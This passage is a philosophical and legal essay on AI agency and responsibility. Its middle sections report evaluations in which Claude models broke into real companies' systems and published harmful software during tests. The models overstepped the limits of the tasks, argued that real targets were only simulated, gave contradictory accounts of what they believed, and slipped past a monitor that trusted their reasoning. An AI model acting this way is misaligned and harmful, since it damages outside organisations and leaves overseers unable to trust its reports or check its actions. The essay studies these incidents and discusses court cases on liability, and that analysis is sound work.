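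In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) set different conditions, drawn from theories of mind that start from living bodies. An autonomous agent must be a product of its own activity, must generate its own norms or goals, and must be the origin and continuing source of its interactions with its surroundings. An animal meets the first condition because its activity keeps it alive. They argue that a language model fails the first condition because its activity doesn't even directly affect it, fails the second because its goals come from elsewhere, and meets the third only in part. They call it a "library-that-talks", which can carry out purposeful tasks without having purposes of its own.

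Their first condition is the hardest for a language model to meet and the one a defender is most likely to reject. It explains why an animal has something at stake in what it does. But it would also exclude a perfect replica of a person if someone else maintained the replica's body, and it is not obvious that such a replica would be unable to act. The third condition depends more on engineering. A chatbot waits for a message, while a model running in a loop can continue for hours after one instruction.

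Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, want a threshold for agency that cats can pass and that an artificial system might. It's up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent depends on its environment, its repertoire of possible behaviour, and what it has learned and achieved so far. Its actions and goals must change these in turn. This condition is stricter than Butlin's minimal agency, because the system's own history has to keep shaping what it does. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that language models were "not agents yet", but thought that adding a lasting memory and outside tools might be a way to make them agents. Engineers have since built many systems of roughly this kind. Whether these systems pass depends on whether the memory changes what they go on to pursue, or only stores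 facts that help them finish the task they were given.

Interpretationists, who follow Dennett's approach to beliefs and desires, are more willing to say that language models want things. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take this approach to them. On this view, whether a model wants to be helpful, for example, depends on how much of its behaviour we can predict by assuming that it does. A model could therefore want things even though it has no body to keep alive and somebody else gave it its goals.

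Freire and colleagues report a related argument by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, that the impression of talking to somebody soon disappears with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, but survives long exchanges with a modern language model. Freire and colleagues reply that models get less accurate as conversations get longer, and that better performance might only strengthen the illusion. The first reply relies on a weakness that later models may not have. The second is more serious, but an interpretationist, who thinks wanting something is just a matter of behaving in the right patterns, will ask what the illusion is an illusion of.

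The case of the program that copied another program's moves is a better objection, because the program's apparent goal vanished as soon as the pay-offs changed. An interpretationist can accept this and ask for evidence from a wider range of situations. By that standard, a single couplet is very little evidence. We would learn more about what an instance wants by giving it a long task, putting obstacles in its way and seeing what it gives up to finish.

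## Claude models attack real companies during a test, and what they meant to do

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that three Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation had entered the computer systems of real organisations. The models worked for about 10 to 34 hours and met many obstacles, so these incidents offer more evidence about what a model is pursuing than a couplet can.

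Each task was a computer security exercise in which a model had to find a piece of information hidden in a made-up company's systems. The instructions said that the model had no internet access but set no limits on where it could look. Because of a mistake in the set-up, it did have access.

If a running model can act at all, what one of these models did can be truly described in many ways. It worked on an exercise, entered a computer system, entered a real company's system, and did so without the company's permission. It may have done some of these things intentionally and not others, just as Hamlet meant to kill the man behind the curtain but didn't mean to kill Polonius. What it did intentionally depends on what it thought it was doing, and at first the main evidence about that was what it had written.

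### A false belief

In July, Anthropic put most of the models' conduct down to a false belief. The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they reached were part of the simulation. So Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, the training that is supposed to make a model behave as its developers intend. (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.)

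If this is right, the models have the same excuse as Anscombe's man with the squeaking saw, because they were not aware that they were attacking anybody real.

The July account already described how a model called Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that if the site was real, publishing there would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the site wasn't real, partly because the computers around it gave the year as 2026, which was in fact the correct year. When outside systems began installing the software, the model took them for scripted actors.

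In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew much of the earlier explanation. It said "We should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed", because the only basis for them was what Claude said it believed. Anthropic now found two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, interpreting the evidence in whatever way favoured carrying on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm.

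The later assessment is based on what the models said, what they did when researchers edited the evidence shown to them, and what their internal activity suggested.

### Seventy-nine per cent and one per cent

The researchers showed each piece of evidence that Mythos 5 had received during the incident, by itself, to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether the evidence came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet only three times, or in about 1 per cent of cases. It had described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72 per cent of cases and ignored the question in the rest.

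So the model could recognise signs of reality. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the original model had been told that there was no internet access, while the copies saw each piece of evidence without that context. An actress on a film set is right to take a police car for a prop, even if she would think it was real in a photograph. The copies also had to answer the question, whereas the original mentioned it only when it came up.

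Some of the gap was therefore justified, though probably not all of it. If the film set went on for miles and the police began arresting people, the actress ought to wonder whether it was really a set. Anthropic points out that Mythos 5 was doing things such an exercise was unlikely to require, such as looking for cryptocurrency, and that it never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

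The researchers also paused the record of the incident at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to publishing the software, it acknowledged in nearly nine answers out of ten that they might. By the time it published, it almost never did, although the evidence that the site was real was still there. The model acknowledged possible harm more often when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read (27 per cent of answers, against 13 per cent otherwise).

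Sometimes the model admitted a small chance of real harm, and the researchers asked why it was going ahead. In 56 per cent of these cases it took back the admission and said there was no risk. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7 per cent. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When the researchers pressed the model, it called this figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent.

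A person who answered like this would seem to be lying or deceiving herself. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, but argues that when two of its answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report of what it believes. That is right, but we can't tell from the contradiction which answer is honest, or whether either is.

### Taking the reason away

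Davidson's challenge is easier to take up with a model than with a person, because researchers can return to a point in the record, change the model's input and let it continue, as many times as they like.

The researchers went back to the point just before Mythos 5 committed itself to publishing and added signs that the site was real. It went on with the plan at about the same rate as before, roughly 45 per cent, although the share of runs in which it said the site might be real rose from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent. If it had gone ahead because it took the site to be simulated, it should have held back when the site looked real. In one run it wrote that it was looking at the real site or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless". Adding signs that the site was simulated made no clear difference to what it did either.

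The model's description of its situation had changed almost completely, but its behaviour had not. This is good evidence that the reason it gave was not the reason it acted on. However, the model's reason for publishing, if it had one, was that this might lead to the hidden information. The claim that "it's only a simulation" was supposed only to remove a reason against publishing, as a patient's consent removes the usual objection to cutting someone open. So the experiment tests whether the reason against publishing mattered to the model once it had grounds to think the site was real, and apparently it didn't matter much.

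A defender of the July explanation could reply that the model said only that the site *might* be real, so it still had its excuse if it thought a simulation more likely. The researchers therefore tried a stronger edit, a line stating outright that the computer at the other end was live on the public internet and not a replica. After reading this, Mythos 5 never continued by the original route, though in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way of doing the same thing.

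This result helps the defender a little, because it shows that the model's view of its situation could affect what it did. But it also shows how little doubt the model needed to continue. It would stop if told the target was real, but not if it merely had good evidence. Someone who fires into a tent, and would hold back only if she were certain that a person was inside, can't excuse herself by saying she wasn't certain.

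Another objection is that Mythos 5 may have gone ahead in the original run because it believed it was in a simulation, and found some other justification in the edited runs, like the shopper who went out for avocados but would otherwise have gone out for yogurt. The experiment can't rule this out. But if a model finds a new justification whenever the old one fails, no single justification explains why it continued.

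### Real, but permitted

Opus 4.7, an older model, couldn't find the information it was looking for in the made-up company's systems. It then found a real company with almost the same name, entered its systems, and read and changed its data. In its reasoning, it described the company's website and users as real. When researchers interrupted the record to ask whether the company was real, it said yes 89 per cent of the time, but 75 per cent of the time it also said it had permission to be there. When asked what the system was, it thought the most likely answer was that a real company had made an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise.

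If that was its operative reason, further evidence that the company was real should make no difference, and evidence that it lacked permission should stop it. The researchers tried both:

| What the researchers added | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | About 67% |
| A notice in the company's system that access was not permitted | About 23%, nearly all of which involved only reading |
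| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

We would predict these results from what the model said. So Opus 4.7 seems to have acted intentionally under the description "entering a real company's system", but may not have under the description "entering it without permission".

However, a prohibition can do more than correct a mistaken belief about permission. It also gives a new reason to stop, so it might stop somebody who had never thought about permission. A walker who crosses a field without wondering who owns it will often turn back at a sign. Opus 4.7 may have been more like this walker than like somebody who thinks the farmer has invited her. When the researchers replayed key moments, it considered ownership or permission in its reasoning in only 1.5 per cent of runs. When they asked who exactly had given permission, and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model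 conceded every time that it had none. It seems to have formed the belief that it had permission mainly when somebody asked. In legal terms, this looks more like negligence than recklessness, since a moment's thought would have corrected the mistake.

### Sixteen clarifications

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident in July with Mythos 5, which its researchers had deliberately given internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst of these, the model tried to get a harmful change accepted into software that a stranger maintained, and in its reasoning it called the stranger a "persona".

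In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put the model back into a simulated version of this situation. During long tasks, software condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. After the researchers added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

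Puzzlingly, 16 clarifications had less effect here than one line had in Anthropic's experiment. The tasks were different, but the position of the information may also have mattered. Anthropic's line was in the last thing the model had read, while AISI's clarifications were in a summary of older work.

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked models whether the maintainer was real, and found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in their answers. The most common one in Mythos 5's answers was that the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and so must be bait for one. Many real programmers keep such a file. Another was that the exercise must have a solution, so this route must be part of the exercise. This argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often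 than less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain its mistakes. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", and suspect that the motive was to finish the task.

It is striking that all the bad arguments supported the same conclusion, but the researchers knew that the maintainer was real, and people notice a bad argument more quickly when they know its conclusion is false.

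Other models behaved similarly. Six of the seven that the researchers compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three of them showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. How inconsistent a model appears therefore depends partly on the question it is asked.

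### Traces of doubt

Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internal activity for signs of what the model believed. One tool translates this activity into short passages of English. The model had explicitly called its surroundings simulated at 234 steps. At 44 of these (19 per cent), the translation described something as real, although nothing in the nearby text did. A second tool measures how closely the activity resembles what usually comes before a particular word. Using this tool, Anthropic found traces of words like "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions where the model was confidently describing a simulation, slightly more than the 8.2 per cent in comparable text.

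This might mean that the model had doubts it didn't express. But Anthropic treats the evidence as weak, because the first tool can produce false output and the second gives only scores for single words. A translation that describes a web page as "real" may also mean only that the page loaded and worked. In about 4 per cent of the answers in which the model denied doing harm, the first tool repeatedly produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic acknowledges that these phrases may only describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

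Even an accurate translation would not show that the model believed what the translation described. Arghal and colleagues read a map of a grid from another model's internal activity, but altering that activity didn't always change the model's moves. To show that the traces of doubt in Mythos 5 were part of what it believed, somebody would have to strengthen or remove them and see whether the model acted differently.

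### Self-deception, recklessness or momentum

People who deceive themselves usually have some grasp of the truth and avoid it because they want something else to be true. The one-sided arguments and the model's greater candour in private both fit this description. But after its early remark that publishing would be "NOT okay", there is little evidence that Mythos 5 had any grasp of the truth during the incident. Habit is another possible explanation. Models spend much of their training in simulated surroundings, and Anthropic suggests that they may have learned to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025 per cent of its training episodes, Mythos 5 had excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that nothing was real, which was true of those episodes. Such a habit would bias a model's conclusions without any effort to avoid the truth. So the experiments are much better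 evidence of bias than of self-deception.

We can call the model reckless if it thought real harm was possible and went ahead, without deciding what it really believed. This describes the edited runs very well. It fits the original run less well, because the model seldom mentioned the possibility there after the first few steps. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models often attack without considering harm. Depending on the model, 11 to 57 per cent of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

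Perhaps Mythos 5 continued mainly because it had already started. The researchers tested this by inserting a reminder that the model was limited to the systems named in the task. When the reminder came immediately before the model's next step, the model stopped in 90 per cent of runs. When it had taken one more step since the reminder, it stopped in 55 per cent, and after three more steps, in 40 per cent. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", and saw the same pattern in the other two models.

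On Bratman's account, intentions are supposed to resist reconsideration, so momentum is not really an alternative to intention. Mythos 5 seems to have gone wrong by keeping its plan after learning something that should have made it reconsider. Momentum also can't explain how the model got as far as it did. The model took more than a thousand steps to publish the software, and whenever one approach failed, it looked for another. In this it was more like a climber who finds the rope sticky and shakes it off than like the unnerved climber.

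Other results suggest that breaking into systems was not the models' goal in itself. The third model in the July disclosure, an internal research model, lost access to its target partway through and attacked strangers' systems instead. When researchers replayed the task and told the model it could stop without penalty if the task had become impossible, it stopped in every run within four steps of losing its target. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic discovered later, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up but failed because of a software fault. It tried seven more times before the session ended, and entered a stranger's system in the meantime.

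Or Mythos 5 may have had no belief about whether its surroundings were real. Its answers varied with the wording of the question and with who would read them. After software condensed the record of its work, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from almost nothing to about 40 per cent. An interpretationist would credit the model with whichever beliefs best predict its behaviour. Neither belief predicts it well, since a model that believed it was in a simulation wouldn't be expected to carry on when the signs suggested otherwise, nor would one blunt sentence be expected to stop a model that believed its surroundings were real. We can predict its behaviour better by supposing that it pursues the hidden information unless something it has just read clearly rules out the next step. This attributes a goal to the model but no settled view about its surroundings. Similarly, a man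 running for a train may knock into several strangers without forming any opinion about whether he has hurt them.

This is the most economical reading of the evidence, and it fits recklessness better than it fits an honest mistake.

If it is right, Mythos 5 published the software intentionally, because every approach it tried was aimed at doing so. It didn't aim to harm the strangers who installed the software, and that harm was at most a side effect, like the environmental damage Knobe's chairman caused. The model did, however, set out to enter a security company's database, which it later did using what it had obtained. Whether it intentionally entered a *real* company's database is less clear, because an agent with no view about whether a company is real can hardly mean to attack a real one. But the model can't fully claim the excuse of the man who didn't know his saw was squeaking, because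 it had itself raised the possibility that the company was real.

### How far to trust the replays

Anthropic acknowledges that the replays have limits. They start partway through, so the record already contains the model's earlier misconduct, which may encourage more of it. In the longer replays, another Claude model simulated the outside world, and language models graded most of the results. Comparisons between edited and unedited runs are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

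Building a whole new test avoids the first problem, but makes it hard to distinguish a model that does harm only in simulations from one that would call anything a simulation. In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had described its situation as at least partly fake, which this time was correct.

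The difference between a model's professed and operative reasons also matters to anyone supervising it. When Anthropic ran an automated monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers gave it the actions without the reasoning, it flagged about 50 per cent.

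Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the models. AISI did its own analysis, though it shared and discussed its findings with Anthropic. In September, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate the Anthropic incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. No findings from that investigation appear to have come out by early December. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, relied solely on Anthropic's August risk report.

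## An airline's chatbot and a trading program, and whose act it is

A company that finds a Claude model in its systems may not care much what the model believed, but it will want to know who is responsible for the damage. Courts have already considered versions of this question in cases involving much simpler programs.

### A bereavement fare

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. Moffatt went to the airline's website to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. The answer linked to another page of the site, where the airline said that it did not accept claims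 after travel.

Moffatt paid full fare in both directions and put in a claim within a week. In February an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay the refund. It argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for the whole site.

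Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation. It required that the airline owed its customers a duty of care, that it had carelessly given misleading information, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on this and lost money. Rivers found all of this proved. Air Canada couldn't say why a customer should trust one part of its website more than another. He awarded the difference between the full and reduced fares, which he put at $650.88, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02. (The two fares he lists add up to ten dollars more than the total he used, so Moffatt seems to have lost ten dollars to a slip in addition.)

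Air Canada offered no evidence about what kind of program its chatbot was. It could have been a language model or a list of fixed replies. Rivers didn't need to know which, because he found that the airline itself had been careless.

### Ten bitcoin for one ether

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to ask what somebody knew. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own program placed about 98 per cent of the orders that kept the market supplied with buyers and sellers. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, which could no longer read prices from other exchanges and stopped placing orders. The supply of orders ran down over six days. The exchange's software then wrongly calculated that two traders who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price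 available.

The best price available came from B2C2, a company that traded through its own program. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written the program to base its prices on other people's orders. He had also given it a fallback price of ten bitcoin for one ether, in case there weren't enough orders. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2's program sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for about 3,093 bitcoin. One of the buyers owned only 13.5 bitcoin.

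Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's main defence was that the buyers had made a mistake about the price. In Singapore, a mistake by one side can undo a contract if the other side knew of it, or should have known and behaved unconscionably. But no human knew about these trades until they were over.

The majority held that the knowledge that counts is the programmer's, from the time of programming until the contract is made, so it would have counted if Boonen had learned of the fault that week and left his program running to profit from it. The court asked whether he had set the price when he knew or should have known that only somebody making a mistake would accept it, and whether he had meant to take advantage of this. It found that he had not. He wanted to keep the program running and to protect his company if something strange happened, and he thought it unlikely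 that anyone would trade at that price. The majority also doubted that the buyers had made the relevant kind of mistake, since both programs had worked as designed and the buyers' only error was to assume that the exchange wouldn't fail.

Applying this test means, in effect, deciding under which descriptions Boonen acted intentionally. A woman who sets a mousetrap catches the mouse intentionally, even if she is asleep when the trap closes. Boonen likewise set his price intentionally, about ten months before the trades. But he did not intend to profit from Quoine's breakdown.

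One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He thought the court should ask what any reasonable trader would have concluded on seeing these trades, and that the answer was obvious. Boonen had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning under the heading "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them don't agree to be bound by whatever results from an obvious malfunction. The majority answered that the email showed only what Boonen thought afterwards. The majority was right about Boonen's state of mind, but Mance was asking whether B2C2 should keep a windfall that it had recognised as an error within hours.

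### Petrol on the flames

Air Canada would have had a better case if a stranger at the airport had given Moffatt the wrong advice. Lawyers explain such cases by a principle from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959). Suppose a man throws a lit cigarette into the bracken at the edge of a forest, and a breeze carries the flames into the trees. He caused the forest fire. But if the flames were dying down and a stranger deliberately poured petrol on them, the stranger caused it. When somebody freely and knowingly brings about a result she intends, we usually don't trace it back to whoever gave her the opportunity. This is why the accordion effect, which lets us describe what someone did by its consequences, extends less easily through other people's actions.

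The principle applies only if the second person's act is free and informed. If a doctor secretly fills a syringe with poison and a nurse injects it, the doctor has killed the patient. The principle also doesn't protect people who were supposed to prevent what happened. In 1948 an English court held a decorator liable for jewellery stolen from a client's house that he had left unlocked.

B2C2's program was like the breeze, since it followed Boonen's rule without understanding what was happening. Mythos 5, the Claude model that published harmful software during a test, is a stronger candidate for meeting the principle, because it chose among several routes. But if it had no settled view about whether its surroundings were real and wasn't aiming at the harm, its conduct was neither informed nor intended in the way the principle requires.

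A system can also act without breaking the chain. If a man leaves a lit candle within reach of his dog and the dog knocks it over, he can't blame the fire on the dog, though the dog did something. Hart and Honoré were writing about human acts, and freedom and knowledge are also what we look for when deciding whether a person is responsible. So knowing that a machine acts isn't enough to tell whether its output can break the chain.

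Suppose a future system did meet the conditions. It knows a company is real, understands the damage and is free to stop, but breaks in anyway. A user who had given it an innocent task would be like a client whose builder burgles the house next door, and we wouldn't normally say the client caused the burglary. The maker's position would be closer to the decorator's, because preventing such conduct is part of making the system safely. The victim might still have nobody to sue except a maker who had been careful. According to the law firm Wiggin, the Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews English law, warns of "liability gaps" of this kind.

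### A defence that California has removed

California has passed a law to prevent one such gap. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since January 2026, civil defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". They may still offer other evidence about what caused the harm or what they could have foreseen. If a company sued Anthropic in California over one of the intrusions, Anthropic couldn't argue in its defense that the model acted autonomously, but it could argue that someone else's carelessness caused the harm.

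The law firm Baker Botts finds the law's rationale in a remark IBM made in 1979. If computers make decisions but can't be accountable, accountability passes to the people who built, modified or deployed them. The argument needs another premise, because a storm can't be accountable either and nobody has to answer for it. That premise is presumably that these people chose to put the system to work and could have tested it, restricted it or left it switched off.

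English lawyers have mostly concluded that they don't need a new statute. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which doesn't bind the courts. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026), the taskforce thinks a business can't escape responsibility for a falsehood just because a chatbot produced it, so Moffatt might well have won in England too. It also thinks developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for harms they couldn't foresee. This protects developers much as a break in the causal chain would, but without treating the model's output as anybody's free act.

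### Tool, employee, proxy, group

What one thing does can count as the act of another in several ways. The simplest is when the first is a tool of the second. When a cook uses a blender, the mixing is the cook's act. The Singapore International Commercial Court (2019), which first heard the Quoine case, compared a trading program with a blender. The judge said that with a blender we look to the knowledge of whoever put in the ingredients, but with a trading program we look to the programmer's knowledge, because the person who switches the program on doesn't determine how it works.

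This fits B2C2's program very well, since Boonen chose the rule that produced the price. It fits Air Canada's chatbot equally well if an employee wrote the reply. But if a language model composed it, nobody at the airline chose the sentence or knew about it. The Singapore judges emphasised that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. But determinism can't be quite what matters, because a language model with the randomness removed would also be deterministic, and its programmers would still have had nothing in mind about bereavement fares. The taskforce's draft came closer. According to the law firm CMS's *UKJT consultation*, it defined AI as technology that is "autonomous", which covers unpredictable outputs, opaque reasoning and limited control by the user.

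Air Canada's phrase put the chatbot among its "servants", an old legal word for employees. This was an odd choice, because employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If the chatbot had been an employee, Moffatt would have had an easier case, because there would have been no need to show that the airline was careless in checking it. But this kind of liability requires an employee who has committed a wrong, and, as Pinsent Masons notes, the taskforce's draft assumes that AI has no legal personality in English law and so can't be liable itself. In the Quoine case, an employee at the keyboard would have noticed the absurd price, and her knowledge would probably have counted as B2C2's. Mance came close to imagining such an employee in his test, but the majority refused to do so because both sides had chosen to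 trade without one.

A proxy is someone whose words or signature count as another person's. When a shareholder's proxy votes, the shareholder has voted. *Social Agency for Artifacts* (Symons and Abumusab, 2024) describes a Google system meant to attend meetings for people and deliver their talking points. Unlike the other models, this one explains how the chatbot's sentence came to be Air Canada's representation, since the airline had put the chatbot there to answer customers. The Singapore court treated contracts in a similar way, citing an English case in which insurers were bound by policies that software issued without their knowledge, because they had invited brokers to use the software. Quoine had asked the trial judge to go further and treat the programs as the companies' legal agents, but he declined to decide the legal relationship between them. He didn't need to, since a ticket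 machine in a car park can also bind its owner to a contract, though nobody thinks the machine understands what it is offering.

The last possibility is that the act belongs to a group. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organisations are agents in their own right, partly because their procedures can lead to decisions that most of their members would have voted against. Rivers's remark that the chatbot was part of the website suggests a similar view. Air Canada told Moffatt one thing through its chatbot and the opposite through its web page, so the company contradicted itself. This view adds little in B2C2, since Boonen had written almost the whole program himself. It would matter more if hundreds of people had trained the system and none knew enough to be the programmer whose mind the Singapore court wanted to examine.

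No single model fits both rulings, because the courts had to decide different questions. Rivers had to identify a careless party, and it was enough that the airline ran the website. The Singapore judges had to determine what somebody knew. The proxy model is enough to establish whose contract it was, but the judges still had to treat the program as a tool in order to identify the person whose knowledge mattered.

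### Acting, causing and answering

As Rivers understood it, Air Canada argued that the chatbot made the statement, so the chatbot was responsible for it, and therefore the airline was not. Neither conclusion follows. The dog that knocked over the candle acted and caused a fire, but it isn't answerable for the damage. And even when someone is answerable, others may be too, as when two burglars commit a burglary together.

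The questions can have different answers in other ways as well. A storm can cause damage without acting, and an employer may have to pay for a crash in which she did nothing. B2C2's program was certainly among the causes of the trades, but by most of the tests philosophers have proposed for artificial agents, it was even less of an agent than a program that learns to win a game. Mythos 5 probably acted and caused harm, but that doesn't settle whether it is answerable for doing so.

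California's phrase "autonomously caused the harm" combines acting and causing, but the statute doesn't settle whether AI systems do either. It only stops defendants from using the phrase as a defense. Giving AI systems legal personality wouldn't settle these questions. The Law Commission mentions it as a "perhaps radical" option, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, and it might be a convenient way to decide who pays even if the systems never did anything.

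Whether a system acted can still affect how much we blame the people around it. Symons and Abumusab think that when a Tesla crashes while driving itself, we can't fairly divide the blame between the driver and the software's developers until we know which decisions the car made, though we needn't blame the car itself. They add that a driver isn't morally responsible for what anti-lock brakes do too quickly for her to notice. The brakes are a doubtful example of agency, since they respond to a skidding wheel much as a thermostat responds to the cold, but the point about blame doesn't depend on whether they are agents.

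### Cheese and grapes

Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, argues that no system built on reinforcement learning could be morally responsible for what it does. Suppose a system gets ten points for reaching cheese and none for reaching grapes. If it knows where each move leads and makes no errors, it will always go for the cheese. It can't learn to prefer the grapes either, because the points are the standard by which it learns. If the cheese is replaced with something harmful and the grapes with something good, the system can't knowingly and competently do the good thing or learn to prefer it, so Sripada concludes that we shouldn't blame it for doing the harmful one.

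He considers several possible solutions. Adding randomness only makes the system less predictable. A second layer of learning could change what earns points, but that layer would need its own fixed standard. One could reward the system for doing whatever morality requires, but another system might, by bad luck, start out with a reward for doing whatever its selfish interests require, and moral arguments would then have no effect on it.

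This goes beyond the complaint that a machine's goals come from its makers, since Sripada thinks people may be learners of the same kind. If we are, he says, we aren't truly responsible for anything either. Someone confident that people are sometimes to blame can instead conclude that either we are not such learners or being one is no excuse.

The argument also assumes that a system pursues its reward. Reward shapes a model during training, but the finished model may pursue something else. It can also know whom it is harming without knowing what would have been rewarded. Sripada could reply that the model didn't choose these other aims either. But people probably don't have to be able to choose against their deepest aims to be responsible. A shopkeeper so honest that she could never knowingly cheat a customer still deserves credit for her honesty.

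List and Pettit's work on organisations suggests an argument on the other side. They hold that a company can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and has enough control to act on its judgment. None of this requires a body or a human brain, and List has argued that an AI system could in principle meet the same conditions. B2C2's program clearly doesn't, because it couldn't judge anything. Mythos 5 comes closer, since in replays it could often judge an attack to be out of bounds and still carried it out. We would call a person who did that culpable, but the model may not have had enough control to act on its judgment, in which case it fails the last condition.

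Even a system that met all three conditions would be hard to hold to account. According to Legal Futures, the Law Commission pointed out that there would have to be some way to punish an AI system that committed a crime. A fine has no effect on a system that owns nothing, and deleting one running copy of a model leaves the other copies unchanged.
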